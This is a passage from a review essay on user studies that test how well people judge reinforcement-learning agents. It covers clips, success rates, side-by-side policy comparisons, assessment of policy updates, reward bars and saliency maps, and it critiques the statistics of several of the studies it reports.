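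Some of this may be due to the participants. Frost and colleagues suggest that crowd workers have little experience of reinforcement learning and little time to study an agent. They propose testing developers, who could learn the task and how agents tend to behave. Developers might well think of comparing the starting rooms, but this study doesn't show whether they would.

In other respects the experiment was easier than real use. The grid was simple enough for the researchers to write the exploration policy by hand. The policy picked a reachable square at random and went there, so it covered the rooms evenly. In a more complicated environment, the researchers would have to train the exploration policy, and it might never find the places where the agent fails. Only the starting position changed, and the agent's behaviour was easy to tell apart from the alternatives. Clips that barely help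 under these conditions are unlikely to help more when the exploration is patchy and the failures are subtle.

Watkins and colleagues advise against relying on critical states in new conditions. The 14.6% score in the first task is consistent with that advice, though it comes from only ten people.

### Would a number work better?

A developer who can send the agent to every room and record it can also count how often it succeeds from each one. Anyone who believed that the agent "succeeds from the top-left room and fails from the other three" could have answered nearly all the questions about that agent in the second task. Frost and colleagues wanted to go beyond such summary figures, and clips have an advantage when success is hard to define or when the way an agent fails matters. But the study had no group that saw only the figures, so it can't show whether watching the agent adds anything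 to them.

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use success rates. The researchers recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the rest 16 household tasks that real robot arms had attempted, such as moving a tea bottle to the refrigerator. Participants saw a picture of the robot before each attempt and up to four pieces of information: an estimate of its success rate on the task, a description of how it would probably fail, its success rate on a similar task, and a description of how it had failed there. The estimates were real test results, presented to participants as the robot's own predictions. Participants answered questions about the robot, then watched it succeed or fail.

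Only the estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved predictions, and people who had it were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so a person who always predicted success would have been right about that often. This comparison, which is not in the paper, may be slightly unfair to the participants because they never made yes-or-no predictions. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred predictions from how strongly people agreed that they were confident of success, and counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

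Participants' opinions about the information were again a poor guide to its effect. More participants called the success rate on a similar task useful (84%) than any other item, including the estimate for the task itself (79%), yet it didn't significantly improve their predictions. Nineteen participants said their use of such results depended on how similar the tasks were. An owner has to make the same judgement when moving a vacuum from the hall to the bedroom. Three members of the research team had matched the tasks by the skills they required, but tasks that require the same skills can have different success rates.

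The robots in this study weren't trained by reinforcement learning, and each question concerned a single attempt, whose outcome even a perfectly informed person would often predict wrongly. In Frost and colleagues' second task, the outcome depended almost entirely on the starting room. The success rate for each room alone would probably have been much more useful for predicting success there than an estimated rate was for the robot arms.

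### Tools that search for unusual situations

A uniform spread of starting points wastes clips if the agent behaves in the same way from most of them. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, instead search for starting points that lead to different behaviour. Their program uses an evolutionary algorithm, which begins with a random set of candidates, combines and alters the best of them, and repeats this over many generations. Each candidate is a starting position. The program runs the agent from there and scores the resulting run $\tau$ against the set $\mathcal{T}$ of runs it has already collected:

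$$F(\tau,\mathcal{T}) = D_g(\tau,\mathcal{T}) + \min_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\left\|\begin{pmatrix}D_l(\tau)\\ C(\tau)\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}D_l(t)\\ C(t)\end{pmatrix}\right\|$$

Here $D_g$ measures how far the run's path lies from the nearest path in the set, $D_l$ is the share of the environment that the run covers, and $C$ is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. A run therefore scores well if it goes somewhere new, or if its coverage and certainty differ from those of every run in the set. The score does not use the reward. In the grid experiments, the search lasted 40 generations and kept ten runs, few enough for a person to watch without tiring.

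Altmann and colleagues compared three versions of a policy for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The versions were trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps. With more training, scores from the usual starting position rose slightly, but scores from the starting points that REACT found varied more and their median fell. The researchers think this is probably a sign of overfitting, or learning the training conditions too specifically. Random starting points didn't reveal this difference. A developer who saw only the scores from the usual position might have released the version that coped worst with unusual starts.

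Altmann and colleagues argue that REACT would allow a person to assess a policy properly, but they tested it using computed scores, without participants. The follow-up paper, *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), also used computed measures instead of human judgements. One of these, fidelity, is intended to capture how well a set of runs represents the policy. In an empty grid, REACT's runs scored about 0.75 and runs from random starting points about 0.35. Strangely, a search that aimed directly for high fidelity reached only about 0.25, so it is hard to know how much weight the measure deserves.

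User studies have tested tools that show altered pictures of a game. The 2019 paper on Atari agents, whose long-term aim was a tool for acceptance testing by end users, included a study with 30 non-experts in machine learning. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), non-experts had to decide which of two agents playing Space Invaders was flawed. That is a realistic question to ask before deployment, but it concerns a fault the agent already has, and a person could answer it without knowing where else the agent would fail.

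A test of REACT with people would also have to check whether it makes them too pessimistic about the agent. REACT's search favours runs that differ from the rest, so a viewer may see several failures from positions where the agent will rarely start. Someone who takes those ten runs as typical could reject a good agent, just as viewers of ordinary clips seem to have trusted a bad one. The clips that Frost and colleagues recorded from evenly spread starting points shouldn't have this bias if all starting points are equally likely in use, but a viewer still has to notice where each run began.

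## Comparing two policies side by side, including before and after an update

A developer who has retrained a robot vacuum has to decide whether to replace the old version with the new one. One way to decide is to watch a summary of each version's behaviour. Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir argue in *I Don't Think So* that summaries made separately are badly suited to this comparison. Their alternative shows two agents acting from the same state. A later study used similar displays to test whether people can tell a good update from a harmful one.

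### How separate summaries hide a difference

HIGHLIGHTS picks the most important moments for a single agent. Two competent agents will often have the same important moments and act the same way in them. For example, if two robot vacuums both stop at the stairs and return to their docks when the battery is low, their summaries will look alike, even if only one cleans under the furniture.

Summaries that show different situations are also hard to compare. If one video shows a vacuum at the stairs and the other shows one with a low battery, a viewer can't tell how either vacuum would handle the other's situation. One vacuum may look worse only because its clips show harder moments.

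### Finding where two agents part ways

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, called DISAGREEMENTS, needs the agents' Q-values and a simulator that can be rewound:

1. Run one agent, the leader. In every state it reaches, check which action the second agent would take.
2. If the actions differ, let the second agent act on its own for a few steps and record where it ends up. Then rewind and let the leader continue.
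3. After ten simulations, swap the roles and repeat, because the leader determines which states come up.
4. Rank the disagreements by importance and keep the top five, leaving out near-duplicates and clips in which the agents have met again just before the end.
5. Show each disagreement as a clip with both agents on the same screen.

The ranking depends on where the agents end up, because a disagreement that looks serious may not affect the outcome. For example, two driving agents may overtake a vehicle on opposite sides, each rating the other's choice as poor, and then reach the same spot.

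Q-values from two agents may be on different scales, so the algorithm first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1. An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and $V(s)$ is the sum of the two agents' values. If the leader ends up in state $s_L$ and the second agent in state $s_D$, then

$$\text{importance} = |V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

The table applies this to two vacuums, a sound one and the confused one from the earlier example, which avoids a black rug but not the stairs. The numbers are invented. Each sum gives the sound vacuum's value first.

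| Where they disagree | Sound vacuum ends up | Confused vacuum ends up | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table leg ahead | Past the table, on the left: 0.7 + 0.7 | Past the table, on the right: 0.7 + 0.7 | 0 |
| Edge of the black rug | Across the rug: 0.7 + 0.6 | Back where it came from: 0.7 + 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Top of the stairs | Back on the landing: 0.7 + 0.7 | At the foot of the stairs: 0 + 0.2 | 1.2 |

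HIGHLIGHTS would leave the stairs out of the confused vacuum's summary, but DISAGREEMENTS puts them first because the two vacuums act differently there and both assign a low value to the result.

But the algorithm can't find a fault that both agents share. If the old and new versions both drive off the stairs, they never disagree there, so no clip shows the fall. Versions of one agent trained in the same rooms could easily share such faults. A joint summary may therefore help a developer choose between two versions even when neither is fit for use. The algorithm also follows each disagreement for only a few steps, so a choice that strands the vacuum ten minutes later will rank highly only if the Q-values reflect that outcome.

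### Frogger and motorway driving

Amitai and Amir first tested the joint summaries with three agents that play Frogger. The expert trained for 2,000 games. A second agent trained for just as long but was worse at detecting oncoming cars, and a third trained for only 1,000 games.

Seventy-four crowd workers each saw one kind of summary. One group watched a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent. The other watched two joint videos, one with each agent as leader, slowed down so people could follow both frogs. Participants then chose the better player in each of three pairs and earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

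The researchers plotted the success rates in a bar chart. The 2021 version of *I Don't Think So* also gives effect sizes. For right-or-wrong answers, the effect size is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

| Pair | Average scores | Gain in correct choices over HIGHLIGHTS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against limited vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | About 49 percentage points | < 0.001 |
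| Expert against less trained | 110,000 and 50,000 | About 49 percentage points | < 0.001 |
| Limited vision against less trained | 55,000 and 50,000 | About 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

The gain was 49 points, so at most 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group could have chosen the expert. That is no better than guessing, even though the expert scored at least twice as much as either of the others.

A single clip may explain much of this. The expert's HIGHLIGHTS video included a scene of the frog hopping between logs, and participants wrote that the frog seemed indecisive. The expert's summary was part of both comparisons with the largest gains, so this one clip could have distorted both results. The gain was half as large for the pair that didn't include the expert. The right answer for that pair is also less certain, because each average comes from only ten games and the two differ by just 5,000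 points.

In the second study, 45 crowd workers judged the agents' priorities instead of their skill. Three agents drove on a simulated motorway. One had been rewarded in training for speed and a clear road ahead, another for distance from the nearest vehicles, and the third for speed and driving in the right-hand lane. Each worker used both kinds of summary and said which of two agents showed more of a given trait.

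For one pair of agents, people did significantly better with joint videos (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, they did worse with joint videos, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In some of those clips, the car that was supposed to keep a clear road ahead was alone in its lane, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate. Each summary had only five clips, so chance differences in which clips were selected can affect the results as much as the method does.

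Neither study found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction. Most of the motorway participants considered the two kinds of summary equally useful.

The joint videos showed different moments from those in HIGHLIGHTS and put both agents on the same screen. The experiments can't show which change helped, because no group watched both agents together in randomly chosen states. The next study included a similar group.

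### Five rounds of feedback in a gridworld

Often one of the two policies is an update of the other, and the person judging it may have asked for the change. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this in a gridworld, a board of squares where an agent collects coloured balls, avoids lava and heads for a goal. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. The agent lost 3 points for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these values at the start, took a quiz and played three practice games.

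They then went through five rounds of feedback. In each round they watched the agent on one board and corrected any move they disagreed with. The system then offered a new policy from six that the researchers had trained in advance with different reward weights. From the policies close to the current one, it chose the one that agreed most with the participant's corrections so far. An update could therefore match the corrections but perform worse on other boards. The researchers told participants that updates could make the agent better or worse.

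| Condition | What participants saw after each update | People analysed |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | A notice; the update took effect automatically | 69 |
| Same board | Old and new policy on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 | 76 |
| Contrast board | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

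The researchers recruited 308 people on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and analysed data from 280 after excluding anyone who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check.

In the three groups with demonstrations, participants could accept or reject each update. Solomon and colleagues gave every choice a local score, based on which policy did better on the corrected board, and a general score, based on which did better on average across the 18 boards. The general score is closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing an update.

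By the general score, the contrast-board group made more correct choices than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). The random-board group also saw both policies side by side, so the contrast-board group's advantage over it came from the choice of board. By the local score, the same-board group did best, ahead of the contrast-board group (p = 0.04) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001).

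| | Same board | Contrast board | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates judged correctly, general score | 42.0% | 72.7% | 0.0002 |
| Helpful updates judged correctly, local score | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.004 |
| Agent's skill compared with one's own (1 to 7; 4 = equal) | 3.13 | 3.64 | 0.026 (one-sided) |
| Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations | 4.98 | 4.90 | Not significant |
| "Helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 | 0.042 |

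The groups differed most on harmful updates. People who saw the same board accepted 58% of them, and people who saw the contrast board accepted 27%. The contrast group was also slightly better at recognising helpful updates by the general score, so it wasn't just more suspicious of every change.

Satisfaction ratings would have given a developer no reason to choose the contrast board, and answers to the question about feedback would have favoured replaying the board that people had corrected. That makes sense, because the replay shows people most directly what their corrections did. It shows less about what the new policy does elsewhere.

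### The paid choice at the end

After the fifth round, participants chose whether to play the next game themselves or let their agent play it, with a bonus that depended on the score. The contrast group delegated most often, but only its difference from the random-board group was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Its differences from the same-board group (p = 0.068) and the group without demonstrations (p = 0.078) were not significant, even with one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

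More delegation isn't necessarily better, because someone who plays better than their agent should refuse to delegate. On average, participants in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves, and Solomon and colleagues had deliberately made the task easy enough for people to spot the agent's mistakes. The researchers didn't compare each agent's score with the score its owner would have earned, so we can't tell who chose correctly.

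There is better evidence that people in the contrast group relied selectively on good agents. The agents of those who delegated had higher average scores than the agents of those who played themselves (p = 0.006), and no other group showed this difference. The contrast group's agents also finished with a higher average score (9.77) than those of the random-board group (9.02) and the group without demonstrations (8.11). The paper reports no significant advantage over the same-board group.

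### The assumption that updates help

Solomon and colleagues expected people to assume that their own feedback had improved the agent, and they interpret the many harmful updates that people accepted as a sign of this. The assumption was fairly good in this experiment. In the group without demonstrations, 65% of updates raised the average score across boards, so someone who accepted every update without watching anything would have been right that often.

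That group's updates took effect automatically, so its accuracy equals the constant-answer score. The contrast group was more accurate (p < 0.0001). In the studies described earlier, neither the clips from new starting points nor the success rates for robot arms clearly raised accuracy above the constant-answer score.

The 42.0% figure is weaker evidence of a mistaken assumption that feedback helps than it seems, because many harmful updates did improve play on the corrected board. In the group without demonstrations, 74% of updates improved the score on that board, but only 65% improved the average score. So at least 9 in every 100 updates, or about a quarter of the harmful ones, improved the score on the corrected board without improving the average. If the same-board group saw a similar mix, a viewer who judged that board perfectly and relied on it would have accepted at least a quarter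 of the harmful updates, whereas the group accepted 58%. A belief that feedback helps may explain some of the difference, but it could also be that more than a quarter of the harmful updates improved the score on the corrected board.

In a direct test, people would accept or reject an update before seeing any evidence. The group without demonstrations could have taken this test, but nobody asked them to choose.

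Experiments with other kinds of AI system suggest that people don't always expect their feedback to help. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 crowd workers output that they said came from a face detector but had prepared by hand. The workers saw three rounds of 30 images. Some corrected the errors and believed that the system was learning from their corrections between rounds, while others only marked each output as right or wrong. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

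The people who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, however its accuracy had changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors more easily after fixing them. Participants could also distinguish the three accuracy trends. Those who saw accuracy rise reported the most improvement, and those who saw it fall reported the least.

Only the people who made corrections had believed the system was learning, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of correcting from the effect of that belief. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, varied the two independently, reusing part of the earlier data and keeping accuracy at 80% throughout. Among 107 people, believing that the system was updating made no significant difference to estimated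 accuracy, perceived change or trust. On average, participants thought the face detector was less accurate in the third round than in the first. In a second task, where a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, participants thought the system had improved, although its accuracy hadn't changed either.

People can therefore see a decline or an improvement where there is none, and the direction may depend on the task. Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differed because a face has one correct location, while which words reveal a passage's subject is partly a matter of opinion. Corrections to an agent's moves could have one right answer or be partly a matter of opinion. These systems gave one answer at a time, which a person could check at a glance, so the results are only a loose guide to how people judge agents that act over many steps.

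### Choosing the board requires the answer

To find the contrast board, the system has to calculate both policies' scores on the available boards, using the same scoring rule that defines the right answer. It can then average those scores and report when an update made the agent worse. A participant who believed that report would have been right about every harmful update, compared with 72.7% for people who watched the videos. Solomon and colleagues had no group that saw the averages, so the study can't show that a demonstration adds anything to them.

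The policy that does better on the contrast board can be worse on average. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 8 points less on the 18th. Its average is 0.5 points higher, but it does worse on the board with the biggest difference. A viewer who judges by that board will reject a good update. The paper doesn't report how often the better policy on the contrast board was also better on average, so it's unclear whether the contrast group's mistakes came from misreading the videos or from correctly reading a misleading board.

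A rejection in that example might still be wise if the 8 points represent a fall down the stairs, but it would count as wrong in the experiment, which defines the better policy by its average.

### Decisions counted as if they were people

The statistical tests in the update study must have treated each decision as a separate observation, which is a problem because each person made several. The study used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first is higher, with ties counting as half. This count, called $U$, can't exceed the number of pairs. The 73 people in the contrast group and 62 in the same-board group form only 4,526 pairs, but the published $U$ for the main comparison is 24,771.

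For harmful updates, the published percentages and $U$ value are consistent with 56 correct decisions out of 77 in the contrast group and 29 out of 69 in the same-board group. If the decisions were independent, the difference of about 31 percentage points would be 3.7 standard errors. It would stay significant with a design effect (the increase in variance from repeated answers by the same person) of up to about 3.5. Nobody faced more than five updates, so even if all were harmful, a correlation of 0.2 between a person's answers would give a design effect of only 1.8. The main result therefore probably remains significant after allowing for repeated answers, but the same board's overall local advantage over the contrast board (p = 0.04) could easily lose significance.

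The two groups also judged different updates. A participant who rejects a bad update keeps a better policy, and the next candidate is then more likely to be worse than the one they have. The harmful updates in the contrast group may have been easier or harder to recognise than those in the same-board group. The bank held only six policies, which allow at most 15 pairs, so the study is weak evidence of how people would judge updates to other agents.

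### When the score leaves something out

Developers can't rely on average scores alone, because the scores don't capture everything that matters. Amitai and Amir point out that often neither agent is clearly better. Some buyers want the safest self-driving car, while others would accept a little more risk to arrive sooner. A side-by-side video lets each buyer judge the agents by their own priorities.

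Even specialists find it hard to write a reward function that captures what they want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study in which 11 participants chose between reward functions in a small test environment where practitioners had previously struggled with reward design. For some choices, participants saw a measure of how well each reward function agreed with an expert's preferences between runs. With that measure, the rate at which they picked a reward function that produced a well-performing agent rose by 41%.

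Some robotics researchers already compare policies without a shared score. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) had evaluators at seven academic institutions run more than 600 double-blind pairwise tests of seven policies on real robots. The evaluators chose their own tasks and settings. Their combined preferences gave a more accurate ranking of the policies than conventional centralised testing did. Hiding which policy is the update would be a simple way to stop people from favouring it because it is new, although someone who has just corrected an agent may recognise the updated version.

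Developers often have more than two versions to compare, and DISAGREEMENTS handles only pairs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning judged simulated robots' behaviour in pairs or in groups. With the group display, they gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and in seven of ten sessions the policy trained on those preferences was better. The study used the preferences to train agents, so it doesn't show whether a group display would help experienced users choose between finished ones.

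A rule that selects clips by score can miss behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Suppose that a new vacuum collects 3% more dust but also tugs at the curtains. If the extra dust comes from behind the curtains, the room where the scores differ most will probably show the tugging. If the tugging happens in a room where both versions collect the same amount of dust, the contrast rule will skip that room. DISAGREEMENTS would detect that the two vacuums act differently there, but it ranks clips using Q-values learned from the same dust-based reward, so the clip might not make the top five. Selecting clips only by differences in the vacuums' paths would be more likely to include it. REACT searches for varied behaviour in this way, though for one policy at a time.

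None of these studies tested whether people notice a harm that the score omits. In the gridworld, the score shown to participants also determined which answers were correct, so they had no reason to look for anything else.

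## Adding explanations of single decisions to what users see

A side-by-side video can show that two robot vacuums act differently in the same spot, but viewers have to work out why. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that influenced a decision, and a reward decomposition splits the decision's expected reward into its sources. Four experiments added one or both of these explanations to what people saw of an agent. Reward decompositions helped people describe the agent's goals, while saliency maps had borderline effects at best. None of the experiments had people judge whether an agent was good enough to use.

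### One decision, two displays

Suppose the vacuum's battery is at 20%. It can clean the hall, close to its dock, or go for a pile of crumbs in the kitchen. The Q-value is 10 for both, so the totals give no reason to prefer either. A reward decomposition shows what the totals consist of:

| Expected reward from | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | 11 | 19 |
| Dead battery | −1 | −9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

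The penalty for a dead battery is 10 points. If later rewards count in full, the agent's estimates imply a 10% chance of getting stranded after choosing the hall and a 90% chance after choosing the kitchen. An owner who would have to retrieve the stranded vacuum has a good reason to prefer the hall.

To produce these bars, the agent learns a separate Q-function for each source $c$ and takes the action with the highest sum. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, used a method that corrects every part after each step of training:

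$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R_c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, $R_c$ is the reward just received from source $c$, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent takes there. The bars therefore show the numbers the agent acts on, although those numbers may not describe the world accurately.

The saliency maps in the same study need a further calculation after training. For each object $u$ on the screen, a program alters the object, feeds the altered state $\tilde{s}_u$ to the agent and measures how far an estimate moves:

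$$\Delta_u = \left|\,Q_c(\tilde{s}_u,a) - Q_c(s,a)\,\right|$$

The larger the change, the brighter the object appears on the map. The same calculation works for the total Q-value. For the vacuum, removing the crumbs might lower the kitchen's total from 10 to 2, and charging the battery might raise it from 10 to 18. Both changes are 8 points, so the crumbs and the battery reading appear equally bright.

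But the crumbs count in favour of the kitchen and the low battery counts against it. The map doesn't show this difference because the formula discards the sign. An owner who sees the battery reading highlighted may well conclude that the vacuum is conserving its charge, even if it then heads for the kitchen.

### Bars, maps, both or neither

Anderson and colleagues tested the two tools on 124 university students, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, it had to attack an object, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city, in one of the map's four quarters. Participants first predicted the target. They then saw what the agent did, with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither, depending on their group. Each group had 30 to 32 people.

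At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They also added small bonuses for details and deducted a little for mistakes.

The paper shows the scores only in charts, so the table estimates the differences from the published test statistics, in standard deviations.

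| Comparison | Estimated difference in score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools against neither | 0.74 (about 23 points) | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 0.31 | 0.086 |

Of the three groups with explanations, only the one with both tools scored significantly higher than the group with neither. The paper concludes that people needed the combination. But the separate effects of bars and maps add up to 0.77, almost exactly the effect of using both, so there is no sign that either tool depends on the other. With about 31 people per group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the bars, but the combined effect was large enough to detect.

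Much of the gain from the bars may also come from one of the four ideas, that the agent maximises its score. Of the 62 people who saw bars, 36 mentioned this idea, compared with 10 of the 62 who saw no bars. Each idea was worth 25 points, so this difference gives the people with bars an average advantage of about 10 points. Their total advantage was about 14 points, if scores varied as much overall as they did in the two groups in the table's first row. The tutorial had already described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Nearly every reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise its score, so knowing this doesn't help anyone tell a good agent from a bad one.

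### The cost of more information

People who saw reward bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation. At every decision, people who saw both took longer than the extra time for bars plus the extra time for maps would predict. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, the shorter report on the same experiment, reports that the group with both tools ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

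Some of this burden may come from the design of the display. It had 24 bars, one for each combination of six reward sources and four actions, and each bar had five maps. People in the maps-only group saw a single row of five maps. The group with both tools therefore had more detailed maps as well as the bars, and a simpler combination might have been less tiring.

The extra information did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. They made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so they could learn only from earlier explanations. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions.

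| Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people without explanations were right |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with both tools did worst, and people with neither did best |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing |
| 3, 4 and 7 | The two groups with bars did best |

At decision 6, one participant who saw no explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both tools considered the agent's own health, then which objects were friendly, then which enemies had more health, and chose the wrong quarter.

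Bars helped when the agent's priorities differed from common sense. Enemy tanks appeared in decisions 3, 4 and 7. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy, even if a tank was attacking a friendly city. Damage to tanks was not one of the six reward sources, so people who had studied the bars had a reason to expect this. Only 19 people predicted decision 4 correctly, and 13 of them had seen bars.

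But people who saw only the bars paid less attention to the game. They mentioned the current situation in an average of 9.1 of their 14 explanations, compared with 11.6 for people who saw neither tool. Some people in the bars-only group tried to imagine the next set of bars instead. At decision 10, where the agent's own health probably mattered, everyone in that group was wrong.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports studies in which explanations of how different sources of reward affected an agent helped people who weren't AI experts predict what it would do. Participants also preferred these explanations to common alternatives. The system builds them from extra models, called influence predictors, which are trained to capture the effects of the reward sources without changing the agent's architecture. However, someone can predict an agent's next move without knowing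 whether it usually succeeds.

### Choosing the clips matters more than adding maps

The Pacman study by Huber and colleagues compared random clips with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, each with and without saliency maps. The maps came from a different method, which works backwards through the neural network from an action's Q-value to find the parts of the picture that contributed most to that value. The maps appeared as green highlights on the video.

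The three agents had different rewards. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned points only for large pellets, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. Participants picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They then judged which agent played better in each of three pairs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

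| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction when analysing strategy (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Selected clips improved the object scores significantly, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). They also improved choices between agents significantly without maps (p = 0.014), but not with them (p = 0.18). People were more satisfied with selected clips when analysing strategy, but not significantly so when choosing between agents.

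Maps did not significantly improve any measure. The result closest to significance was with random clips, where correct choices rose from 54% to 65% when maps were added (p = 0.062). With selected clips, the rise was one percentage point. Someone deciding what to show a buyer should therefore work on selecting clips first.

Maps may even have done harm, since adding them to random clips halved the score for naming important objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement (p = 0.965), so a test for harm would have given p of about 0.035. This result may be due to chance, because nobody had predicted it and it is one of many comparisons.

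People who saw maps wrote slightly better descriptions of the agents' strategies, scoring 2.13 against 1.50 among those who saw selected clips (p = 0.088). The gain came mostly from people noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pacman. Because all three agents did this, noticing it couldn't help anyone choose between them. Most participants did not seem to use the maps much. Fewer than one in three mentioned the highlights when justifying their answers about strategy, and even fewer did when choosing between agents.

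### Reward bars and selected moments

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Yael Septon and colleagues, replaced the maps with reward bars. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Pacman study. In two studies, they tested 127 people on four agents driving on a simulated motorway and 159 people on three Pacman agents. Participants saw random or selected moments, either as short videos without bars or as still images with them. For each pair of reward sources, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, they said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

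Bars significantly improved the answers in both studies, whether the moments shown were random or selected. The evidence was stronger in Pacman (p < 0.001) than in driving (p from 0.014 to 0.018). Without bars, selected moments led to better answers than random ones only in Pacman (p = 0.002). With bars, the selection of moments made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues argue that the combination still helped when an agent's priorities were close together. They give two examples:

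| Correct answers | Random videos | Selected videos | Random images with bars | Selected images with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver put speed ahead of changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman put eating ghosts ahead of small pellets | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The driving example fits the argument, although the confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap widely. In the Pacman example, participants who saw both selected videos and bars did no better than those who saw only selected videos, and all four groups scored below the 33% expected from guessing. The agent's Q-values for ghosts and small pellets were similar, so the bars could give participants little information.

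The Pacman result also depends on how the researchers determined the right answers. The maze contains so many small pellets that an agent may focus on them even though each is worth little. Because the reward settings alone don't determine an agent's priorities, the researchers watched each agent play several full games and looked at its Q-values. But the bars also show Q-values, so participants with bars could see part of the evidence the researchers had used. The driving study, which had a weaker result, was a fairer test because the agents' priorities came from their reward settings.

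Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited their task too well, since it concerned agents' priorities. A buyer wants to know more than an agent's priorities, because a robot vacuum can prioritize dust, as its owner wishes, and still get stuck under the sofa every day. People did better with bars than with videos but were no more confident or satisfied, so their ratings were a poor guide to how well they did, as in other studies.

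### A map shows where the influence lies, and viewers supply the reason

Viewers can misinterpret a correct map, as the maps of Pong agents illustrated. Septon and colleagues point out that people, especially those without training, often struggle to infer how the marked features affect a decision. In pilot tests by Huber and colleagues, an agent's attention was spread over the screen because it had not yet learned which information was important. Some people thought the agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

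The way researchers introduce the maps may encourage this mistake. Anderson and colleagues told participants that a map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". We can usually assume that a human driver who looks at a pedestrian knows what a pedestrian is and wants to avoid a collision, but a bright patch on a saliency map doesn't justify assuming either about an agent.

Some maps aren't specific to the action they are supposed to explain. Huber and colleagues checked theirs by replacing the layers of the agent's neural network with random values, starting from the output. The maps changed, so they depended on what the agent had learned. But they depended too little on the final layers, which turn what the network has detected into a value for each action. As a result, the maps barely distinguished between actions. Such a map could look much the same for driving on at the top of the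 stairs as for turning back.

Poor presentation may explain some of the disappointing results. Participants complained that the green highlights were hard to follow on a moving video, so the later studies put reward bars on still images. In the tank experiment, which showed both tools as still images, the estimated effect of maps (0.31 standard deviations) was not far below that of bars (0.46). The gap between maps and bars may therefore be smaller than a comparison of the two Pacman studies suggests.

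### Questions these tools can answer

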